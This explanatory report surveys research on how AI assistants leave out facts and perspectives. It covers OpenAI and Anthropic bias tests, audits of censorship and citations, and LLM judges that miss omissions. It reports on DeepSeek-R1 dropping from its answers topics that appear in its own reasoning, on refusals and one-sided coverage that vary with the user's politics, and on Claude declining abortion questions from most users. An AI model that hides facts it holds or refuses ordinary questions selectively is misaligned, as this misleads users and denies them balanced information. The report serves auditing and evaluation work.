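OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) explicitly includes one-sided omission in its test. The evaluation uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five questions per topic. Their wording ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for example, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one describes an invasion and asks why the country doesn't use its military.

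The company studied its models' answers to find the forms that bias took, and settled on five "axes":

- **User invalidation:** dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms, for example by putting their words in scare quotes.
- **User escalation:** repeating and amplifying the user's political stance.
- **Personal political expression:** presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
- **Asymmetric coverage:** stressing one perspective or omitting others where several are legitimate and the user didn't ask for one side.
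- **Political refusals:** declining to answer a political question without a valid reason.

A language model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer on all five axes and gives it an overall score from 0 (no bias) to 1. OpenAI wrote reference answers to show what objectivity should look like and used them to check the grader while refining its instructions, but even these answers score above 0.

In OpenAI's own test of political bias, the older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors and did better on every axis. Bias was slight on neutral questions and moderate on charged ones, with charged liberal questions having the largest effect. When bias occurred, its three most common forms were personal opinions, escalation and asymmetric coverage, which means omitting or playing down a perspective.

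The definition of asymmetric coverage excludes some important omissions. It concerns political perspectives rather than facts, so an answer that lists a vaccine's benefits but leaves out a rare side effect may not qualify. It also exempts answers to users who asked for one side. For example, one of the test questions is about the biggest costs of an open border with Mexico. An answer that listed only costs would arguably be what the user requested, but it would leave out the opposing case even for users who had never heard it.

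The scoring makes a consistent lean hard to detect. An answer gets a higher bias score whether it omits the conservative case or the liberal one, so a model that always omitted the same side could have the same average as one that omitted each side half the time. Galeazzi and colleagues' Selection Index has the same limitation. OpenAI could fairly easily track the direction of the bias by having the grader record which perspective was missing. With five questions on every topic, it could also check whether answers to conservative users leave out facts that appear in answers to liberal users.

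OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT use and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all responses showed signs of political bias. Most people don't usually ask ChatGPT about politics, and OpenAI says the rarity of politically slanted questions partly explains the low rate. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01 percent of all responses would be 1 percent of the political ones, which is still low.

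OpenAI's results are harder to reconcile with the *Washington Post*'s finding that 80 percent of answers were one-sided. The Post tested a later model, imposed a 30-word limit and accessed the model directly, not through the ChatGPT app. It also counted any one-sided answer, whereas OpenAI's grader scores how serious the bias is. These differences could explain much of the gap, but they mean that a low bias score on OpenAI's test doesn't guarantee balanced answers under other conditions.

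For news, the biggest gap in the evaluation is web search. OpenAI left it out because search involves separate systems for finding and choosing sources, which is a reasonable way to limit a test. But when someone asks about yesterday's events, those systems determine which reports the model can use, and the Stanford researchers traced most of the errors in their news test to that stage. A model could represent every perspective in its search results fairly and still give a slanted answer if the results are slanted.

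### Anthropic's paired prompts and Google's Gemini

Anthropic has reported assessments of political bias for its models since February 2025, and has since automated the test. The test gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives and compares the answers. According to *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests*, from Stephen's Lighthouse, the test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with scores for even-handedness, opposing perspectives and refusals. Anthropic says a model would score poorly if it wrote a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the other.

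This design could catch the lopsided assistant. If the assistant gave nine facts when asked to defend one side and three when asked to defend the other, a grader could easily see the difference by comparing the two answers, even though both were accurate. The grader wouldn't need a separate list of facts. But the comparison would miss any fact that the assistant left out of both answers.

Equal treatment is also not always the right standard. If one side of a question has ten good arguments and the other has four, a model that presents four of each will look even-handed while leaving out six. Galeazzi and colleagues' index has a similar problem when good and bad news are not equally common. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", so the company doesn't present its measure as final.

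Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent for even-handedness, compared with 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 percent for Grok 4, 89 percent for GPT-5 and 66 percent for Llama 4. Anthropic's later models Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95 and 96 percent. Here too, a language model grades the answers, and a second model used as a check disagreed with some of the grades. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, when grading, sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request.

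These high scores and the leanings that Forum AI and the *Post* found can both be accurate, even allowing for different model versions. A model may argue either side equally well when a user asks it to, yet favour one side when the user asks an open question. Asking for a particular side tests what the model is willing to include on request, while an open question tests what it includes by default. Selection bias in the news is also about what is included by default, because readers don't choose which events the paper covers.

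The outside tests agree unusually well on Gemini. It had the highest even-handedness score of those Fortune reported, and it gave both sides most often in the *Post*'s test. Google told the *Post* that it designs Gemini to give balanced responses that don't favour any ideology. Forum AI's results are less favourable, since Gemini's neutrality failures leaned left five times as often as right.

### Which audits could detect a pattern of omission?

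| Audit | Omissions it can detect in one answer | Patterns it could detect across many answers |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard's false-claim tests and the NPR test | At most a missing refutation | None in the choice of true facts |
| Stanford HAI | A missing correction, when the question contains a false detail | Which sources a chatbot rarely or never cites |
| NewsGuard's election audit, as Novaknown reports it | No warning that a source is partisan | A preference for one side's sites, given a count of what each side published |
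| States United | Missing candidates or official websites | Which candidates are usually missing, if researchers record their names |
| EBU | Missing facts or viewpoints that a journalist notices | Which side the omissions favour, if someone sorts the journalists' comments |
| Forum AI | Possibly a missing viewpoint, as part of the neutrality score | A political lean, but not how much of it comes from omission |
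| Schaul's test for the *Washington Post* | A side that is missing completely | Which side is usually missing |
| OpenAI | A missing or neglected perspective | Which perspective is usually missing, if the grader records it |
| Anthropic | A missing opposing view | Weaker answers for one side, if the differences between pairs run the same way |

States United had a complete list of candidates but didn't report which side the omissions favored. The *Post* did report this, but it had no list of the arguments an answer could have included. An audit would need both kinds of information to measure how far the lopsided assistant leans.

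## What do AI assistants leave out, as far as it has been measured?

Researchers have measured the clearest one-sided gaps in Chinese models' answers about Chinese politics. On most other subjects, they have shown that assistants differ in what they leave out, but not that the omissions favour one side. Several of the most detailed studies tested models from 2024 or early 2025, which companies have since replaced, so the exact rates in those studies are mainly of historical interest.

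### Facts about political figures

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) studied how 14 models from 2024 described 2,371 political figures. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three Chinese models and two Russian ones. The prompt was just "Tell me about" followed by the person's name, in whichever of the six official UN languages the model supported. This produced 156,486 answers.

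The researchers looked for two kinds of omission. In hard censorship, the model refuses to answer or gives a placeholder reply. In soft censorship, it answers but omits or plays down key facts without saying so. The researchers don't use either term to imply intent, which they say is often impossible to establish. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models discuss Taiwan's sovereignty, uses "soft censorship" differently, to mean evasive replies, which a reader can spot more easily.

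The models refused only 3.3 percent of the time, but their refusal rates varied with where the person they were asked about came from. DeepSeek and Qwen, both Chinese, refused more often when the person was born in China. The two Russian models refused most often about people born in Russia, and Gemini with its default safety filters refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. The grader also counted some replies as refusals that were not censorship, such as Gemini's reply that there were two famous people called Michael Collins, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut.

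Soft censorship is harder to measure because nobody has a list of what a description of a politician should mention. Noels and colleagues built one from the models' own answers. They used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to check each description against the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and 14 international crimes, such as genocide and corruption. For each item, it recorded whether the description presented the person as helping, harming, both or neither. If at least 80 percent of the models made the same accusation or gave the same credit, the researchers counted any model that didn't as having omitted it.

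Suppose 13 models give a usable description of a general. If 11 of the descriptions mention war crimes, the rule counts the other two as omissions. If only ten mention war crimes, the share is 77 percent, which is below the 80 percent threshold, so the rule counts no omissions. A fact that every model leaves out is therefore never counted. The rule also keeps the rates low, since at most a fifth of the models can be counted as omitting any one fact.

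In English, GPT-4o left out at least one widely reported crime for 9 percent of the 310 accused people from developed countries other than the United States. The next table gives Noels and colleagues' results for nine models in Spanish, using the development goals. Each percentage is the share of people for whom the model left out at least one accusation or one piece of praise that most models included.

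| Model | Average answer length in tokens, all languages | Accusations: born in China (19 people) | Accusations: born in Russia (65) | Accusations: born in the US (74) | Praise: other developed countries (793) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1,011 | 5.3% | 7.7% | 8.1% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o | 1,687 | 5.3% | 6.2% | 4.1% | 11.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 1,893 | 0% | 6.2% | 8.1% | 13.4% |
| Mistral | 2,379 | 5.3% | 12.3% | 5.4% | 10.0% |
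| Jamba | 2,401 | 10.5% | 3.1% | 4.1% | 10.6% |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 2,540 | 31.6% | 35.4% | 20.3% | 41.4% |
| Grok | 2,748 | 0% | 4.6% | 4.1% | 7.9% |
| Qwen | 2,805 | 0% | 3.1% | 2.7% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek | 2,884 | 0% | 6.2% | 5.4% | 10.1% |

DeepSeek and Qwen left out none of the agreed accusations against people born in China, although their refusals might suggest otherwise. But there were only 19 such people, so one omission would have raised the rate from zero to 5.3 percent. The score also ignores refusals, so a model can look very complete if it refuses to discuss the most sensitive people and is scored only on the rest.

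The biggest problem is that Noels and colleagues did not control for answer length, as they acknowledge. Across the whole study, the models that stood out for soft censorship were Claude, China's Wenxiaoyan and Russia's YandexGPT, which also gave the shortest answers, at about 1,000 to 1,150 tokens. The last column of the table shows a similar pattern, because the three models with the shortest answers omitted the most praise, apart from LLaMA-3.2. That model gave long answers but still omitted far more praise and accusations than the others for every region, so it may have been poor at Spanish.

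Wenxiaoyan is the best candidate for soft censorship in a particular direction, because it seldom refused questions about Chinese figures but had high omission rates for them. The evidence is thin, though. In English, the models agreed on a crime for only nine of the 57 people born in China, and the panel was mostly Western, which could make non-Western models look more selective than they are. The refusals in this study show a direction, but the soft-censorship rates mostly show that the models differ in how much they omit.

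### What DeepSeek's reasoning contained and its answers left out

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. If a fact appears in the working but not in the answer, the model had the fact available and left it out. An auditor can therefore identify the omission without using other models to establish what the answer should have contained.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, applied this idea to DeepSeek-R1 in February and March 2025. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles that the Chinese authorities have censored, and asked the model in Chinese to comment on each one. They counted how many of the topic's words appeared in the model's reasoning and how many of those also appeared in its answer. If four appeared in the reasoning and one of those in the answer, the score was 25 percent.

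Twelve topics (1.9 percent) produced an error message or a blank reply. For another 72 (11.1 percent), the reasoning used words from the topic but the answer used none of them. An audit that counted only refusals would have missed these 72.

Omission rates were highest for legal institutions, politics and history, while technology and the environment had no omissions. Most of the 72 answers concerned criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. The omissions therefore lean in one direction, which matches what earlier research found about censorship on Chinese social media. The comparison with ordinary topics is weaker because it covered only 20, including the death of Queen Elizabeth II and "Florida Man". It found no omissions, but even if ordinary topics had the same 11 percent rate, a sample of 20 would contain no omissions about 9 percent of the time.

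Qiu and colleagues also looked for missing words. They gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. R1's answers used words such as "government", "law", "media" and "oversight" less often than V3's replies, and "innovation" more often. The researchers interpret this as suppression of language about accountability, with traces of state propaganda.

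That interpretation may go too far. The words most often missing from R1's answers included "review", "suggestion", "objective" and "improve", which V3 would be expected to use if it had treated the reasoning as a draft and given feedback on it. "Transparency" and "fact" could have entered V3's replies the same way. The 72 answers that dropped every word of the topic are better evidence, although an answer could in principle discuss a topic using other words.

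The method also can't detect a fact missing from both the reasoning and the answer. About a quarter of the historical topics triggered some form of censorship, yet R1's historical answers stayed fairly close to its reasoning. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the model may already have strayed from the topic while reasoning. If so, the reasoning was an incomplete reference list for the historical topics, where completeness mattered most.

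The same model can behave differently depending on who runs it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far models' answers to 100 sensitive questions about China deviated from those of a set of mostly Western models. DeepSeek-R1 deviated in all ten categories, but a version hosted by Amazon did not. Neither version stood out on 100 sensitive questions about the United States, which suggests that the gap is specific to China, though a different set of comparison models might have given a different result. Hosting may not fully explain the gap, because earlier research summarised in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* found that R1's behaviour carried over to other models trained from it.

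### Do current models show the same pattern?

Tests of 2026 models have found large differences in what they will discuss, but most of this evidence comes from measuring refusals. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how often 19 models complied with requests about harmless political claims and about claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied 96 percent of the time for the harmless claims and 18 percent for the critical ones. For Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the rate was 64 percentage points lower for the critical claims. Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts, in addition to any that the model itself refused.

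Compliance dropped by less than 10 points in ten of the 19 models. Claude Opus 5 complied more often for the China-critical claims (83 percent) than for the harmless ones (70 percent), which suggests that it is cautious about politics in general and has no special filter for China. Some successors to the Chinese models from 2024 still show the same pattern of refusals. The test doesn't show what the answers contain when DeepSeek or Kimi does comply.

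Refusals can also depend on who is asking. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports 7,500 conversations with six current systems, in which the user's politics were randomly varied. On abortion, OpenAI's model engaged with all users and mirrored their views, while Google's Gemma refused everyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and almost never answered anyone else. Grok adapted its answers only to conservatives.

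Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the user's politics caused the differences. On abortion, the results for Claude and Grok lean in one direction, but Gemma's blanket refusal does not. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems held the same position for every user. An auditor who always posed as a user with no stated politics would have missed the differences on abortion.

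### Parties and issues before the 2024 elections

Salience is how often a source mentions a person, party or issue. Measuring it can reveal a milder form of omission, in which every party is mentioned but one gets far more attention than the others. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, measured it in the week before the 2024 European Parliament election and the week before the US presidential election. They asked neutral questions such as "Who should I vote for in European elections 2024?" and counted the parties, politicians and issues in the replies.

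The study collected 4,358 pages of search results but only 205 answers from language models, 128 about the European election and 77 about the American one. The models were Microsoft's Copilot, which could search the web, and ChatGPT running GPT-4o, which could not. The 128 European answers were spread over two chatbots, five countries and four questions, or about three per combination. The findings about search engines are therefore much more reliable than those about chatbots.

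For each group of parties, Damião and colleagues calculated:

difference = share of mentions − benchmark share

A positive result means that the system mentions the group more than the benchmark predicts. The benchmarks were an equal share for every group, the polls, the previous election's results and the group's share of press coverage.

Google's results over-represented the radical right by all three benchmarks. The radical right's share of mentions was 30 points above its share in the polls, 32 above its previous election results and 17 above its share of press coverage. These figures imply that its share of press coverage was itself 13 points above the polls and 15 above its previous election results. A chatbot that matched the press exactly would therefore look biased by those amounts when measured against the polls or past results, but unbiased when measured against the press.

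ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more than polls and past election results would predict, but not more than the press did. Someone who thinks a chatbot should give parties attention in line with their support would call this biased, while someone who thinks it should reflect the news would not, or would blame the news.

A benchmark that gives each party family an equal share of mentions can penalise a complete answer. The European Parliament had seven political groups at the time. The researchers sorted parties into five broader families, and two of the groups, the European Conservatives and Reformists and Identity and Democracy, counted as radical right. If a chatbot was asked for the Parliament's parties and listed each group once, the radical right would get two of the seven mentions, or 29 percent. That is 9 points above the equal share of 20 percent, so a complete list would appear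 to favour the radical right.

The American results also change with the benchmark. ChatGPT mentioned issues that matter mostly to Republicans almost twice as often as issues that matter mostly to Democrats. But its emphasis was close to proportionate to how much voters said in surveys that they cared about each issue. Compared with press coverage, it gave less attention to issues that matter mostly to Democrats and to some that matter more to Republicans, and more attention to issues in between.

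Probably no single benchmark suits every question. A complete list is the obvious standard for "What are the European Parliament parties?", and polls are a sensible one for "Who is going to win?". Neither gives the right mix of parties for "Who should I vote for?". Salience also doesn't measure tone, since a warning against a party and an endorsement both count as mentions. The study does find that ChatGPT skews in one direction when the benchmark is voter support, but this finding rests on very few answers from a model that is now two years old.

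### Voting advice in 2026

Newer election studies have larger samples, but most measure which party or candidate a chatbot recommends rather than what it leaves out. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) gave five models 36,300 invented voter profiles during Japan's February 2026 election. Changing a voter's policy views moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while demographic details moved them by at most 7. When the views leaned left, all five models converged on the Japanese Communist Party.

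All five models leaned in the same direction, so a method like Noels and colleagues', which looks for models that differ from the majority, would have found nothing wrong. But the result covers only what the models recommended. It doesn't show whether they left out the other left-leaning parties or described them before choosing one.

In the United States, Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* tracked answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok almost every day before the November midterms. When all four were asked the same question, at least one named a different candidate 42 percent of the time. Alaska News' *AI chatbots are weighing in on Senate races from Alaska to Maine* (2026) reports that Grok named the Republican in 52 percent of its answers across six Senate races, compared with 40 to 43 percent for the other three.

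The gap between Grok and the other three chatbots is more informative than the percentages themselves, because all four answered the same questions. Voting Monitor asks which candidate best fits a given priority, such as limiting oil drilling, so the percentages depend on which priorities it includes. It found that, compared with the polls, the chatbots as a group leaned towards Republicans in three Senate races and towards Democrats in Ohio's, with no consistent lean overall.

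Some of these answers were also extremely incomplete. When the monitor asked a voter's question about the cost of living in Iowa, Grok replied with only the letter next to the Republican's name. Such an answer gives a user no facts about either candidate, and an accuracy audit could check only the choice itself.

### From search query to citation

An assistant that searches the web can lose information when it chooses what to search for, when the search returns a list of pages, when it reads only some of them, and when it chooses what to use and cite. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, followed five current models through these stages. They asked one simple question about each of the 35 Senate races on each of the 18 days before the midterms and recorded 15,750 answers, or five per model for each race and day.

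The models differed from the start in what they searched for. Claude searched for polls in 30 percent of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6 percent. GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and focused on the candidates' positions. Grok searched for almost everything, including how to vote.

The models also cited different sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly those of state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own campaign sites. More than half of Claude's were to news sites, and it almost never cited a campaign or government site. The news outlet cited most often was AP for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the *New York Times* for Grok. When two models answered the same question on the same day, they usually shared less than 10 percent of their sources.

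Claude's searches focus more on who is winning than on what the candidates would do, which is a bias in subject rather than party. Claude's answers may still have included the candidates' positions, since a news story about a race may describe them and the model may know some of them from training. Researchers could settle this by checking the answers against a list of each candidate's stated positions.

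The low overlap in sources doesn't necessarily mean the models rely on different facts, because different pages can contain the same ones. Yahoo, for example, republishes other outlets' stories, so a model that cites Yahoo and one that cites AP could be relying on the same report. But a campaign website and an independent news story about the same candidate are likely to contain different facts. Miyazaki and Thompson's results show that the models use different sources, but they don't show a partisan direction. NewsGuard's election audit found more citations of left-leaning sites, though those sites had also published more.

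Every state has an official election website, and a voter who asks how to register would usually benefit from a link to it. States United found that ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 39.4 percent of its answers in early 2026, and Google's AI summaries did so in 55.6 percent. The other answers left out the best source for correcting any mistakes, though they were not necessarily wrong.

Other audits have also found that AI assistants cite a few sources very often and many others rarely. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports that on news questions, the 20 most-cited sites received a median of 30.7 percent of each platform's citations. Most platforms also cited many sites that the others rarely or never used. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) found a similar pattern in answers to 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They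 estimated that about 16 percent of the cited pages were written by AI. These results don't show which facts the answers left out.

Citations are also an incomplete record of what a model read. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) points to earlier research showing that the pages a model visits differ from those it cites. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), researchers told six chatbots to cite their sources, but Grok 4, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Pro still gave none in 12 to 15 percent of their answers. An auditor who sees only the citations could mistake a source the model read but didn't use for one it never found.

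### How much of each source reaches the answer?

In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) examined the last stage, in which the assistant turns its sources into an answer. They ran 11,000 real Google searches through GPT-4o-mini, with and without web search, and through Google, which sometimes shows an AI summary called an AI Overview. The searches date from around 2018 and cover 11 subjects, from music to politics. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so the results may not apply to current assistants.

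GPT-4o-mini with search and the AI Overviews both relied heavily on Wikipedia, which GPT-4o-mini cited for 49 percent of questions. Social media accounted for 0.1 percent of GPT-4o-mini's citations and 8.5 percent of those in the AI Overviews. Of the 100 sites each system cited most often, only about a quarter were on both lists.

Huang and colleagues measured how evenly the answers drew on their sources. They split the answers to 1,100 questions per system into single facts, about 16 per answer on average, and had another model estimate whether each cited page supported each fact. A page's score was roughly the share of the answer's facts that it supported. Scores averaged 50 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 45 percent for the AI Overviews. The researchers conclude that the AI Overviews captured less of what their sources contained.

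The calculation doesn't quite support that conclusion, because it measures how much of the answer a page supports, not how much of the page's content the answer includes. A 5,000-word article could support all 16 facts and still contain thousands of words of other material that the answer left out. To measure what was lost, the researchers would also have had to split the pages into facts and look for each one in the answer.

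The scores are more useful for comparing sources within the same answer. In the AI Overviews, Wikipedia pages scored 5.4 points above the average source and government pages 3.5 points below it. Social media and forum pages scored 22.1 points below the average, so an Overview can list a Reddit discussion among its sources and use very little of it. Pages with a negative tone scored 13.8 points below the average. If this means that the summaries leave out bad news, they are more positive than their sources, which would matter a great deal for a question about vaccine side effects. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap for negative pages was smaller and not statistically significant.

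Length may explain part of these gaps, as it may for the descriptions of political figures. Pages under 200 words scored 17.7 points below the average in the AI Overviews. But the researchers scored each page by the passage that best supported a fact, so longer pages had more chances to score well. When they averaged over all the passages in a smaller sample, the gap for short pages shrank from 21.7 points to 1.1. If negative pages and forum posts tend to be short, the same flaw could exaggerate their gaps.

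The study also found that answers with web search contained fewer words that express doubt, such as "maybe" and "perhaps". Such words made up 2.5 percent of GPT-4o-mini's words without search, 1.5 percent with search and 1.0 percent of the words in AI Overviews. Some of this difference could be justified, because a model that has just looked up a fact has less reason to hedge. The researchers didn't compare the hedging in the answers with the hedging in the cited pages, so they can't tell how much of the difference was justified.

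### What models leave out when the full list is known

The main uncertainty in nearly all these studies is what the model could have included. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) removed this uncertainty by giving 11 recent models a fixed set of academic papers and asking them to write literature reviews. There were 120 papers in all, and each model had about 30 opportunities to cite each one. A model choosing at random would have cited almost every paper at least once, but each model never cited between 2 and 20 of them. The most cited tenth of the papers received 23 to 30 percent of the citations, compared with about 16 percent under random choice.

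This is unusually direct evidence that models repeatedly leave out the same items. It isn't evidence of political bias, and it may not even be evidence of bad judgement, because some papers deserve more citations than others. Eight human experts who chose from the same papers did not show a broader selection than the models. (The comparison is imperfect, since the experts only picked papers while the models wrote full reviews.)

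However, the leading models' choices overlapped with the experts' about as much as chance would predict, and with one another's about twice that much. The election study found little overlap between models, probably because each had run its own searches and started from different pages. When models choose from the same material, they seem to make similar choices. This is a problem for any audit that uses agreement between models as a reference list, and it means that asking a second chatbot may be a poor way to find out what the first one left out.

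## Why do automated graders miss omissions, and what helps?

People can't easily read thousands of answers, so the largest audits use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. OpenAI's test of political bias, for example, relies on one to spot asymmetric coverage. A judge can check a claim by examining a sentence in the answer, but to find an omission it has to identify something the answer could have contained and then detect that it's missing. Experiments since 2025 show that language models are much worse at finding omissions than at checking claims, and that they improve if they first list the facts and then check for each one.

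### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on the simplest version of the problem. Each model received a document and a copy with about 10 percent of the lines deleted, and had to identify the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to software code. A short program could solve every case by comparing the two versions.

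Scores run from 0 to 100, rising when a model finds missing lines and falling when it lists lines that are still there. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71, and GPT-4o averaged 42. The researchers also tested three of the models on the reverse task, finding text from Harry Potter that had been inserted into poems and code. These models scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86 on the code. Their scores for deletions were about 57 points lower on average. Part of this gap may come from the choice of text, since a sentence about Harry Potter stands out in code, while the deleted lines were ordinary.

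Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism these models use to draw on earlier text. Attention compares a query with a "key" for each position in the text, and the model draws most on the positions that match best. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, has no position and therefore no key. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5 to 52.1.

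These gains fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the placeholders also show the model where to look, which would help a human reader too. Auditors can't use the same fix, since they would need to know what was missing before they could mark it. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for audits because an otherwise thorough answer may lack only one important fact.

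Newer models have largely solved part of this benchmark. The leaderboard on AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* page still has 2025 models at the top, but Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues (2026) reran the test with Claude 4 Sonnet in *Croissant Tasks*. It scored about 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers, but only between 23 and 45 on code, roughly the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An AI agent programmed the rerun from a description of the benchmark, so differences in the set-up may explain some of the change.

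Models from 2026 still have trouble noticing when part of an object is missing from an image. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removed an essential part of an object from each of 452 images and asked nine models whether the part was visible. The models correctly answered no in 40 to 70 percent of cases, with GPT-6.1 Sol at 47 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 70 percent. Human annotators were right 97.6 percent of the time. Images are only a rough parallel to text, but the result makes it unlikely that better models have eliminated the problem.

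Fu and colleagues point out that a model could also solve AbsenceBench and still judge answers poorly, because the benchmark supplies the complete original. A judge of an AI assistant's answer has no complete version to compare it with.

### Grading clinical notes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic task in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Many doctors now use AI "scribes" to turn a consultation into a clinical note, and some developers use an LLM judge to compare the note with the transcript. The researchers tested whether such a judge would notice if the note left out, say, a drug allergy. They did the study at Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI, and they designed the method they recommend. They have released the benchmark, prompts and judgements so that other researchers can check the results.

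The researchers built 500 pairs of notes. One note in each pair is complete according to a list of facts from the transcript, and the other is the same note with a single error. In the 495 pairs used for the main evaluation, 293 of the flawed notes lack a fact and 202 contain an added or altered one. The researchers couldn't use clinicians' existing notes as the standard because all 98 they audited differed from the transcript in some important way.

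They tested eight versions of a judge, covering every combination of three choices:

- whether it checks only that the note's contents are supported, or also that nothing important is missing
- whether it answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10
- whether it grades the note once or eight times

The main measure was how often a judge scored the flawed note below its clean version, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The eight judges' results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

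Telling the judge to check for completeness mostly made it flag more notes, whether or not they had omissions. The simplest yes-or-no judge flagged 9.6 percent of notes with omissions and 8.9 percent of clean ones. With the extra instruction, it flagged 40.3 percent of notes with omissions and 31.8 percent of clean ones. An audit that adds "check for omissions" to its judge's instructions may report many more omissions without identifying them much better.

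Changing the wording of a grader's instructions can still help. Composo's production judge had been instructed not to count omissions as errors. Deleting that instruction didn't help, but adding one to report omissions raised detection from 13.1 to 25.6 percent, while false alarms stayed at 12.1 percent.

These figures come from one GPT-family model answering without reasoning first. In a smaller test, letting it reason raised its score for omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with minimal reasoning, did better on single notes, flagging about 20 percent of those with omissions and 2 percent of clean ones. But its paired score was only 0.68 for omissions, compared with 0.96 for added or altered facts. So a better model can find more omissions, but it still detects them less reliably than added or altered facts.

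### Listing the facts and checking each one

Fox and colleagues got better results by replacing the question "Is anything missing?" with many smaller ones. Their method has four steps:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. In one test, it found about 39 facts on average.
2. A second model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the importance of the rest.
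3. The judge decides whether the note contains each fact.
4. The system flags the note if any fact graded as critical is absent.

The researchers also tested a cheaper version that uses a single prompt to have the model list the facts and then check each one. An automated optimiser wrote this prompt, which worked well only when the model had room to reason. The next table compares the two methods with two of the ordinary judges. Its last two columns apply the measured rates to a hypothetical batch of 1,000 notes, 300 of which have an omission.

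| Method | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged | Omissions found in the batch | False alarms in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge, score out of 10, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% | 25 | 46 |
| Ordinary judge, yes or no, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% | 127 | 225 |
| Separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 74 | 19 |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 111 | 43 |

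Both new methods are clear improvements, but they still miss most omissions. They do better on omissions graded as critical, of which the separate steps find 39.7 percent and the single prompt finds 58.9 percent. The separate steps cost about $0.45 per note, ten times as much as the single prompt, but they identify the missing fact, while the single prompt gives only a score.

The list alone explains only a small part of the improvement. Giving an ordinary judge the list but still asking for one overall score raised its paired score for omissions from 0.57 to 0.63. Requiring a separate verdict on every fact raised it to 0.79.

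Averaging those verdicts loses much of their benefit. Clean notes contained 95.3 percent of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9 percent. The difference is small because an omission removes only one of about 38 facts. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1 percent, a threshold based on this average found 7.6 percent of the flawed notes. Using the same verdicts to flag any note that lacked a critical fact found 20.6 percent. An audit of AI assistants that reports only the share of facts covered could miss a serious omission for the same reason.

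Checking for missing facts also doesn't replace checking for false ones. A note can contain every fact on the list and still include an invented diagnosis. When the researchers scored notes by the share of listed facts they covered, the scores identified notes with added or altered facts less reliably than any of the eight ordinary judges did. The single prompt was very good at spotting both added and altered facts.

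The step-by-step method could have an unfair advantage because it starts by listing facts from the transcript, as the researchers did when they built their benchmark. But a simpler recipe with different prompts had a similar paired score, which suggests that the gain comes from checking facts one by one. The researchers also selected ten cases where the method and an ordinary judge disagreed. A physician sided with the method in all ten, but that physician was one of the paper's authors.

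The methods did less well on real notes from commercial scribes. The separate steps flagged 51.7 percent of notes with a verified omission, but also 22.4 percent of notes with no verified error. The single prompt flagged 85.1 percent and 44.2 percent, respectively. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions that the earlier check missed. After the researchers adjusted the single prompt's threshold, it found 32.2 percent of the omissions with 5.2 percent false alarms. That was still better than the best ordinary judge, which found nearly as many omissions (29.9 percent) but had a higher false alarm rate (9.8 percent).

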